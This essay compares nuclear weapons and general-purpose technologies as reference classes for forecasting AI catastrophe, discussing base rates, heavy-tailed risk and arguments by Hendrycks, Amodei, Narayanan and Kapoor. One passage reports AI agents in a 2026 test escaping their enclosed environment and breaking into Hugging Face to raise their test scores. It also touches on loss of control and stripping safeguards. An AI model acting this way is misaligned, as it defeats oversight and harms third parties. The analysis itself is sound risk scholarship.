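# Nuclear weapons and general-purpose technologies as reference classes for AI

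## Reference classes, base rates and tail risk

Forecasts of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could do often begin with an older technology whose history is known. Nuclear weapons and electricity are two common choices. They lead to very different expectations, so people who agree about the AI systems themselves can still disagree about the likely harm.

Suppose two people have the same information about current AI systems and the companies building them. One compares AI to nuclear weapons and puts the chance that it causes a catastrophe this century, meaning an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, at one in ten. The other compares it to electricity, which took decades to reach most homes and factories and killed people in accidents but never endangered civilisation, and puts the chance at one in a thousand. These figures are illustrative. Both people may be right about AI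 today, but they disagree about which past cases are evidence about its future.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology because its failures could be irreversible and worldwide, and the Industrial Revolution because it raises output and reorganises work. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be predictable and its worst possible effects to be extreme. He may well be right, but this does not give a forecaster a number. It is easier to see how a comparison leads to a number in more modest forecasts.

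### The inside view and the outside view

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the new case to learn from. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he came to see the importance of reference classes and base rates. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making in Israel. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below the others in skill and resources.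 The team carried on, the book took eight years, and no school ever used it.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the team's own method the inside view. The forecaster looks at the plan, the people and the progress so far, and extrapolates. Someone who takes the outside view starts with what happened in similar cases, uses that as a baseline prediction, and then adjusts it for what is known about the particular case. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He rests the method on the more general claim that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen". Much of the dispute over AI is about how to choose that class.

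The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg sets out the method in three steps in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006): choose a class of similar past projects, establish how their outcomes were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. For British road schemes, he and his colleagues used 172 completed projects. Half had overrun their budgets by more than 15%, and a fifth by more than 32%, after allowing for inflation. A planner who estimates £100 million for a new motorway should therefore budget £115 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £132 million for an 80% chance. The planner can do this without knowing anything about the soil or the contractor. To justify a smaller addition, the team must produce evidence that it estimates costs much better than its peers.

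Experiments offer some support for this way of forecasting. Flyvbjerg recounts a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of the peers in their subject. Another group answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores before making the same forecast. Their expectations were 20% lower, though still overconfident. People seem to resist the outside view by habit. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes a strong tendency among decision makers to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. Anyone who says that AI is unlike anything that came before should at least consider whether this habit is influencing their judgment.

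Still, the claim could be true of AI. Flyvbjerg concedes that a forecast based on precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find for a new and unfamiliar technology. Both problems apply to AI. Most building projects avoid them because they use well-known methods, even when the local planners have never tried those methods before.

### The reference class problem

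The British transport ministry classifies guided buses on wheels as road projects and guided buses on tracks as rail projects. Rail projects overrun more, so to have an even chance of staying within budget, a planner adds £15 million to a £100 million project classified as road and £40 million to one classified as rail. The budget for a design with features of both therefore depends heavily on how it is classified.

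The English logician John Venn described the general problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that nine in ten Englishmen who live in Madeira are harmed by it, while nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit. Both statistics can be true because consumptives are a small part of the English population. For John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, the first suggests a 90% chance of harm and the second a 10% chance. These figures aren't enough to decide whether he should go, because neither shows how living in Madeira affects Englishmen with consumption.

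This is the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data don't determine which one to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that would mean records of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira. But he is also of a certain age, with a certain severity of illness, and each further detail shrinks the class until it contains only him and there is no frequency to use. Flyvbjerg's first step has the same tension, since it requires a class broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.

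The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the difficulty arises for people who treat a probability as a personal degree of belief as well as for those who define it as a frequency. A degree of belief needs reasons behind it if it is to guide action, and giving those reasons involves choosing a reference class. Hájek separated the question of what probabilities are from the question of which one to act on. He thought the first question would disappear if every probability were conditional. On that view, Smith has one chance of harm given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional chance of harm. Hájek conceded that Smith would still have to decide which of these probabilities to act on.

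*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise holds that the problem remains when probabilities are recast as degrees of belief, because we still have to work out what objective considerations should constrain those beliefs. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* offers a partial solution for forecasters who make many predictions at once. They can use statistical tools to keep the problem small across the whole set, though not to solve it for any one individual. This helps an insurer with a million customers, but a person forecasting the effects of AI has one case and will observe one outcome.

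### Three uses of a historical comparison

Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons or electricity is not necessarily making a forecast, and treating the comparison as one causes a lot of confusion.

Comparing AI to an earlier technology is often rhetoric. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's slogan that AI is "the new electricity" conveys scale and optimism, and talk of a Manhattan Project for AI conveys urgency and danger. Such phrases direct attention and can be apt or misleading, but they are not based on how often any outcome has occurred.

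A comparison can also serve as a template for institutions. For example, someone might propose an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Whether that would work depends on particulars, such as whether inspectors could find and count what they had to control. Makrehchi uses his comparisons mostly as templates. He draws audits, incident reporting and export controls from the nuclear comparison, and retraining, wage insurance and competition policy from the industrial one, without attaching a percentage to either.

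The remaining use is statistical. The forecaster treats past cases as a sample and counts how often the outcome occurred. Only this use yields a probability, and it requires more than the others: a rule for which cases belong, a definition of the outcome and enough cases to count.

Makrehchi's history of disruptive events shows how hard these demands are to meet. He lists seven: writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange (the transfer of people, crops and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492), the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. He concludes that none was a true singularity, by which he means a break so sharp that existing laws and ways of governing stop working. Zero out of seven is weak evidence of a low base rate, because even if each event had a 35% chance of bringing a singularity, seven in a row without one would still happen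 about one time in twenty. The result also depends on how the outcome is defined. By common estimates the Black Death killed more than a tenth of humanity, so a forecaster who counted catastrophes at the 10% threshold would find at least one in the same list. No such list could include a case of human extinction, because nobody would be around to compile it.

Samples of ordinary projects have a milder form of this selection. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, studied 2,062 public investments and warned that true overruns are probably larger than those in their sample, because badly run projects often release no data.

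Much of the public argument about AI and its precedents concerns rhetoric and institutions, which is reasonable because a society has to choose its institutions somehow. A striking comparison becomes misleading when it raises or lowers a listener's probability estimate even though nobody has counted any cases.

### Tail risk and heavy tails

Even a well-chosen sample can mislead if the forecaster looks only at its average. Tail risk is the probability of outcomes far worse than the typical one, and how much it matters depends on the kind of quantity being forecast.

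War deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which extreme events are common enough that a few of them account for most of the total harm. Many wars kill a few thousand people, but the Second World War killed at least 50 million, 10,000 times as many as a war that killed 5,000. Removing it from a list of modern wars would remove a large part of all the deaths. Human height varies far less. The tallest person in the world is about 1.6 times as tall as the average, according to Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, as quoted in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, and removing the tallest person from a group of a thousand would hardly change the group's average height.

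Height roughly follows the bell curve, or normal distribution, in which extreme values quickly become very rare. A value more than four standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation measures the usual spread) occurs about once in 30,000 draws, and one more than eight above occurs less than once in a thousand trillion. The Pareto distribution is a common model of heavy tails. For events above some minimum size *m*, the chance that one exceeds size *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where the exponent α sets how heavy the tail is. When α is 1, doubling the size halves the chance that an event exceeds it, and one event in a hundred is more than a hundred times the minimum.

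The exponent also determines the average size, which is α*m*/(α − 1) for α above 1. That is three times the minimum when α is 1.5 and eleven times when α is 1.1. At 1 or below, the average is infinite. The average of a growing sample never settles, because sooner or later an event outweighs everything before it. A small change in α, which a forecaster has to estimate from a handful of extreme cases, can therefore change the expected harm greatly.

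Information technology (IT) projects are a well-documented example of tail risk in ordinary business. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 of them and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. On these rounded figures, that sixth contributed more than the whole average overrun, and the other projects must have finished about 8% under budget on average. A manager who had seen ten typical projects would have learned almost nothing about the risk. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 types of project and reports that only IT has a tail exponent of 1 or below. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) similarly concludes that IT projects have no stable average overrun, and that a forecaster who assumes a bell curve badly underestimates the risk.

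The average loss cannot really be infinite, because money is finite and a war cannot kill more people than are alive. But where tails are heavy, the average of past cases can be well below the true average, and a long quiet period is poor evidence about the worst case. Two forecasters could therefore agree entirely about what AI will most probably do and still disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe.

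### The two rival classes

Forecasters who compare AI to nuclear weapons put it in a class of technologies that matter mainly because they can cause mass death or decide wars. On this view, the typical year matters little compared with how likely the worst use or accident is and how many people it would kill.

Forecasters who compare AI to electricity or computing treat it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Such a technology brings its benefits and harms through diffusion, as it spreads from invention through products to everyday use. On this view, the harms come gradually and in many places, so people and institutions have time to adapt.

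## The argument that AI is like nuclear weapons

The most complete case for treating AI as a weapon-like technology comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems. Their subject is superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the systems that lead up to it. Their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

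1. Advanced AI will let some actor kill on a mass scale or gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Most of the expected harm from AI lies in a few extreme events.
3. Defence will lag behind attack.
4. Rivals will race to build the technology despite the danger.

The fitting precedent is therefore a weapon of mass destruction. They leave the claim about extreme events implicit, but the conclusion depends on it.

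In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that AI, like electricity, has uses in almost every sector. They call comparisons with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press useful entry points, but object that these comparisons "fail to emphasize the grave national security implications of AI". They prefer to group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which have peaceful uses, add to a nation's power and can also cause mass destruction. Chakravorti (2026) also prefers the nuclear comparison to electrification, citing systemic risks and the brinkmanship and weak institutions of the early nuclear years.

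This is a reason to consider the worst outcomes when making policy. A forecaster also needs to know how likely those outcomes are, which depends on whether the premises are true.

### What people compare

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have some other part of nuclear history in mind. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, published by Hendrycks's centre, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement ranks AI with nuclear war in importance but gives no probability, and people with different ideas of how AI might kill everyone could sign it.

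Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). In September 2026, he pointed back to a 2014 post in which he had made a similar claim (Denver7, *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat*).

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares AI to different things depending on the issue. On geopolitics, he describes it as "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". On public safety, he compares today's models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He adds that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials, perhaps soon, and would then threaten humanity as a whole. On the economy, he compares AI to the Industrial Revolution.

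Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has drawn mostly on nuclear institutions in his ideas for governing AI. He has suggested an American regulator like the one that oversees nuclear reactors, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also pointed to that agency as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that when Altman addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, he recalled that rival countries had sometimes come together "in the face of a powerful new technology". But in the same speech he described AI going badly as "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI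 control*.

American officials tend to compare the effort of building AI to the effort of building the bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Hendrycks and his co-authors also compare materials. They think advanced AI chips could have the same role as uranium, the scarce input that let states limit the spread of the bomb.

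Scholars draw on an equally mixed set of precedents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that combined nuclear terms with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up the reference lists. She kept works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI, which left 43. She sorted them into four problem areas:

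- The early development of a transformative technology, especially the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the failure of postwar plans for international control.
- International security and strategy, including deterrence and the control of key inputs.
- International institutions and agreements.
- Domestic safety regulation, where the precedent is usually the nuclear power plant.

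Hatz finds three uses for the nuclear analogy that do not depend on AI and nuclear technology being closely alike. Nuclear strategy gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry and stability. Past failures in nuclear policy offer cautionary lessons. For example, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control, which it saw as a way to lock in American dominance. Finally, early nuclear proposals were bold, which makes it easier to discuss equally bold ones for AI.

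This is a good defence of the comparison as a tool for thinking about policy, but it gives forecasters little help because none of the three functions yields a base rate. Hatz also excluded works that discuss the comparison without drawing lessons from a nuclear case, so her sample leans towards people who found it useful. She does report a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars she reviewed, that nuclear history is a sample of one.

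### Mass killing or a decisive advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems could each do serious damage. A state might gain what they call a superweapon, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's critical infrastructure, allowing the state to subdue the rival without disabling its nuclear forces. Other breakthroughs could upset the nuclear balance by revealing where submarines hide, tracking mobile missile launchers or making missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy and 10 million to weapons research. He thinks a war between a country with such AI and one three years behind could be as one-sided as Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

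Easier access to expertise would help terrorists. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that AI could help a similar group do far more harm by guiding it through designing a pathogen, obtaining materials and spreading the pathogen. Because pathogens replicate, even a small release can cause a pandemic.

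They describe several ways people could lose control of an AI system. Companies and armies might come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, or one person might deliberately release a system without safeguards. They treat automated AI research as the most dangerous route. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. If this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and safeguards might not keep up.

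The premise combines two outcomes, a shift in the balance of power and mass death, that a forecaster should keep separate because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. A perfect missile shield would change the balance of power without killing anyone, whereas an engineered pandemic might kill hundreds of millions. Only the pandemic could count as a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity.

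The evidence from 2026 is strongest for computer attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved that level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In July, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models in an enclosed environment. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, the agents exploited a flaw in an internal service, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained information that raised their test scores.

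Nobody died in that attack, but it shows that AI agents can break into a real company without instructions to do so, which makes both the cyberweapon and the loss of control more plausible. Mass killing would take much more. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves rank cyberweapons below nuclear weapons, although long power and water outages could be deadly.

The biological evidence is more mixed. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These are Anthropic's judgments of its own models, and the conclusion about uplift concerns experts who already have money and laboratories, whereas the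 terrorism argument is about lone novices.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks either with AI models or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, against about 7% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

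That range includes everything from a small hindrance to more than a doubling of success. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show what 2026 models would do. It does suggest that a model's good answers to biology questions translate poorly into laboratory skill for its users. So far, the evidence supports the claim that AI makes capable attackers more capable, especially in cyberattacks, but not the claim that it lets almost anyone kill on a mass scale.

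### How abruptly the bomb arrived

Nuclear weapons also brought a sudden jump in explosive power for a given weight. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 technological trends, and measured each by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the new level. Ten events were more than a century ahead of their trends. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit of weight, though the group found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, about 3,400 times the bomb's own weight. The best military explosives of the time released less than twice the energy of their own weight in TNT.

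AI has shown no comparable break so far. Its progress has been very fast but has followed a visible trend. Amodei writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He attributes this to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as computing power increases, which have held for over a decade. Even if AI research sped up tenfold, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, AI would be only about nine years ahead of trend after the first year.

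This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because explosives had improved so slowly that any large gain would represent centuries of progress. A gradual rise in ability can also produce a sudden rise in danger. Suppose an attack requires five steps, each with the same chance of success. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time if that chance is 50%, 33% if it is 80%, and 59% if it is 90%. Steady improvement at the individual steps might therefore produce almost no completed attacks for years and then many.

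The history of nuclear weapons was less abrupt in one respect. The two bombs of 1945 could not have killed a tenth of humanity, and that became conceivable only after years of building larger weapons and stockpiles. Governments had some time to adapt, although they used much of it to expand their arsenals.

### Where the expected harm lies

Whether extreme events account for most of the expected harm depends on their probability. Suppose that ordinary AI harms, such as accidents and fraud that leads to suicide, killed 20,000 people a year, or 2 million over a century. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of today's 8 billion people would kill 800 million. If its probability this century were 1%, the expected toll would be 8 million, four times that of the ordinary harms. At 0.1%, it would be 800,000, less than half. The two tolls would be equal at 0.25%. These figures are illustrative, but they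 show how someone could accept everything said so far about what AI might do and still think that most of the expected harm is ordinary.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate this probability, but they discuss how much risk people should accept. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton settled on three in a million. Calculations put the real risk lower, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that states in an AI race would accept a more than 10% chance of losing control. At Compton's limit, an event that would kill 800 million people has an expected toll of 2,400 deaths.

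The physicists had a definite mechanism and equations for it, whereas there is no agreed calculation for AI. AI companies' statements about the risk also differ. Amodei told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI, if people managed it poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". A month earlier his company had raised its assessment of AI risk from "very low" to "low", according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*. The two are consistent if the rating describes current systems and the warning describes later ones, but the warning cannot then serve as an estimate.

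An extreme event can unfold gradually. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* prefers to compare AI to nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause. In this view, AI disrupts society through cascading effects that begin with disinformation, polarisation and distrust. The comparison changes how the harm happens more than how bad the worst case is, since by many estimates famine after a large nuclear war would kill more people than the explosions.

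### Attack and defence

Wide access to AI might make everyone safer if defenders could use it as well as attackers, but Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in the two areas that worry them most, biology and critical infrastructure. Developing a cure or vaccine takes much longer than releasing a pathogen, which spreads in the meantime, and many viruses still have no cure. Critical infrastructure has a problem they call patch lag. Operators of power grids and water systems leave known flaws open for years, sometimes because the system cannot stop running and sometimes because the company that wrote the software has closed. Defenders have to find every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that the United States spent heavily in the 1980s on a shield against nuclear missiles and never got an effective one.

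They make an exception for software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, which defenders can protect much better. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, described a case of this easier kind when he told the Security Council that "we defended ourselves with AI" after the July attack, as Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reported. He added that his company had used a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. His experience is evidence that AI helps defenders, and that safeguards meant for attackers can get in defenders' way. But the attackers had already broken in, and a software company can repair its systems in days, while a city could not recover from a new virus that quickly.

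Amodei similarly suggests that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage in biology. The premise therefore looks sound for biology and old infrastructure, but doubtful for well-maintained software. This is a problem for the argument as a whole, because AI's dangerous abilities are so far best documented in computer attacks.

### The race

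Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states race because no authority above them guarantees their safety. Each fears that a rival will gain a lasting lead, and this fear can justify extreme measures. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause could work, because armies want exactly the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

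Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, disputes that the race is inevitable. He told the Security Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that companies had chosen it. Some evidence for this came in September 2026, when Amodei called for slowing the pace of development, Altman agreed, and Musk replied "Dario is right". President Trump, however, told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle "something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". If Bengio is right, the race could still continue, but that would depend on decisions people have yet to make.

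Racing also does not by itself make a technology like a weapon, since companies raced to build railways and electrical networks. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses, though there could be one in its military applications. The risk of catastrophe depends on whether competitors cut corners on safety. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a patent race. It implies that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and that investment in safety can raise the risk if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner.

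### The differences between AI and nuclear weapons

Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and conclude that the differences matter more. Their main concern is whether governments could control AI as they have controlled nuclear weapons. A forecaster instead has to ask whether each difference raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, because a feature that makes nuclear controls unsuitable for AI can also make AI more dangerous.

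A nuclear power plant can run without making bomb-grade material, so inspectors can check whether it is making any. An AI model offers no similar check, because the system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Critics in AI Frontiers regard this difference as a reason to reject the nuclear comparison as a basis for policy. AI's wide range of uses does make its typical effects far more benign than those of a weapon. But it mostly increases the risk of extreme harm, since society will want to give billions of people a tool whose harmful uses are hard to separate from its good ones. The main mitigating factor is that defenders will have the tool too.

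AI also has no exact equivalent of fissile material. Advanced chips come close during training, because few places make them and few actors have enough of them. The resemblance breaks down after training, because anyone can copy a model that a company has released openly. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also cheaply remove such a model's safeguards with further training. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who add that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear parallel. Easy copying raises the tail risk. Chips still somewhat limit large-scale use, because running a million copies of a model takes a great many of them, but a person who wants advice on a pathogen may need only one copy.

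Private firms build most AI systems. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount that the political scientist Graham Allison and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger worried that companies competing for primacy may undervalue national interests. Gibbons also sees a resemblance to nuclear weapons, because the head of an AI company can release a model on one person's authority, much as an American president can order a nuclear launch. Private development could raise or lower the risk of extreme catastrophe. Commercial pressure encourages haste and there are more decision-makers, but firms don't plan for mass killing as nuclear states must, and a disaster would probably ruin the firm responsible.

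Gibbons also points out that the harm from AI comes later, through users. A nuclear launch could kill millions within half an hour, while a released model kills nobody until someone uses it for an attack. Police, companies or bad luck could stop the attack at any step after release, which lowers the risk from any one user. But the total risk also depends on the number of users. If *n* people have access and each independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a million users and a probability of one in 10 million each, that is about 9.5%. With one in a billion each, it is about 0.1%. For nine nuclear-armed states with a probability of one in a thousand each, it is about 0.9%.

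Nobody knows the value of *p* for AI, but the laboratory trial suggests it was very low for novices using mid-2025 models. Users are also not independent, because if someone publishes a way around a popular model's safeguards, the risk rises for many users at once.

Finally, Klyman and Piliero note that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has not caused mass deaths, and that nuclear governance was a response to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Critics can fairly say that the physics of the bomb is certain and that mass killing with AI is still a conjecture. But the capabilities are new, so the lack of mass deaths so far provides little reassurance about rare catastrophes. In July 1945, nuclear weapons had not killed anyone either. The absence of a disaster may even raise the risk by weakening the case for precautions. Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at Metropolitan State University of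 Denver, told Denver7 that people would "probably" need a much more significant flashpoint before they took the danger seriously.

Copying and the number of actors are the best reasons to think that AI damage could have a heavier tail than nuclear damage. The damage from a nuclear attack is roughly limited by the number of warheads launched, while the damage from a pathogen designed with AI, or from a system that copies itself, could grow far beyond what the attacker put in. A heavier tail means a smaller exponent α in the Pareto model. About one event in 32,000 is more than 1,000 times the minimum size when α is 1.5, compared with one in 1,000 when α is 1. There have been too few AI disasters to estimate the exponent, so the heavier tail is an inference from how the harm would spread. Nuclear arsenals, by contrast, already exist and would certainly work.

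## The argument that AI is like electricity or computing

People who compare AI to electricity or computing usually care more about how a technology spreads than about the worst thing it can do. They start from the economic definition of a general-purpose technology. In *General purpose technologies ‘Engines of growth’?*, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1995) set out three criteria: wide use, continuing improvement and what they called innovational complementarities, which means that each improvement makes research more productive in the industries that use the technology. For example, better electric motors led engineers to design better factories.

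The rise in models' coding ability over the past four years clearly shows that AI has room to improve. There is also good evidence that AI prompts inventions in other fields. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gave biologists a new research tool, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

How widely AI is already used across the economy depends on whether one counts users or work hours. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults were using generative AI (which produces text, images or code), but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that using AI makes an hour of work about a quarter more productive. The survey behind these figures dates from 2024, and use has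 grown since.

AI is therefore already a general-purpose technology or close to becoming one. But none of the three criteria concerns harm. A technology could meet all of them and still be capable of killing a tenth of humanity, so the argument that AI poses a low risk has to rest on how such technologies spread.

### How factories adopted electricity

The best-known study of slow diffusion is Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David, an economic historian, wrote it partly to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by then. Thomas Edison's companies opened their first central power stations, which used dynamos to generate electric current, in London and New York in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half of it until about 1920. Productivity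 in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. The growth of electric motor capacity accounted statistically for roughly half of that acceleration.

The delay came largely from the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of the building, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Managers had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors. The whole system turned even when only a few machines were working.

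Early buyers of electric motors usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy and changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

To do this, they needed new buildings, and an owner with a working steam plant had little reason to tear it down. They also needed cheap electricity from large power stations, and architects and managers who understood the new layouts. Better motors could not speed up most of these changes. The gains did not show up clearly in productivity figures until about 40 years after the first power stations.

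### The argument in premises

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies this history to AI. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the label doesn't imply that AI will matter little. Narayanan told *Persuasion* that he expects AI to transform cognitive work as earlier technologies transformed mechanical work.

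They separate AI methods, applications and adoption, and argue that the three advance at different speeds. Paul Ohm, a law professor, gives a legal example in his 2026 review of their work for Jotwell. Developing a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion.

Each stage has obstacles that slow progress. A model can pass the bar exam without being useful to lawyers, because their work differs from answering exam questions. A product that does well in tests can also fail in use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Even when a product works, organisations must change their routines to use it, and sometimes governments must change the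 law.

The argument from this history to a low risk of catastrophe has four premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. The effects of such technologies arrive through slow diffusion, even when the underlying methods improve quickly.
3. Slow diffusion gives people and institutions time to adapt.
4. The harms of AI will therefore be spread out and will resemble those of earlier technologies.

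Catastrophe is therefore unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to each premise, but they aim to describe what they see as the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. The median outcome does not determine how likely extreme outcomes are, so a forecaster who cites the essay as evidence of a very low risk is drawing an inference that Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

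In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The economic argument is that better models will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is mainly that people can keep control of AI without first giving it the right goals, and that keeping control this way does not look especially hard. They say someone can coherently accept one argument and reject the other, so a forecaster who infers safety from slow adoption is conflating the two.

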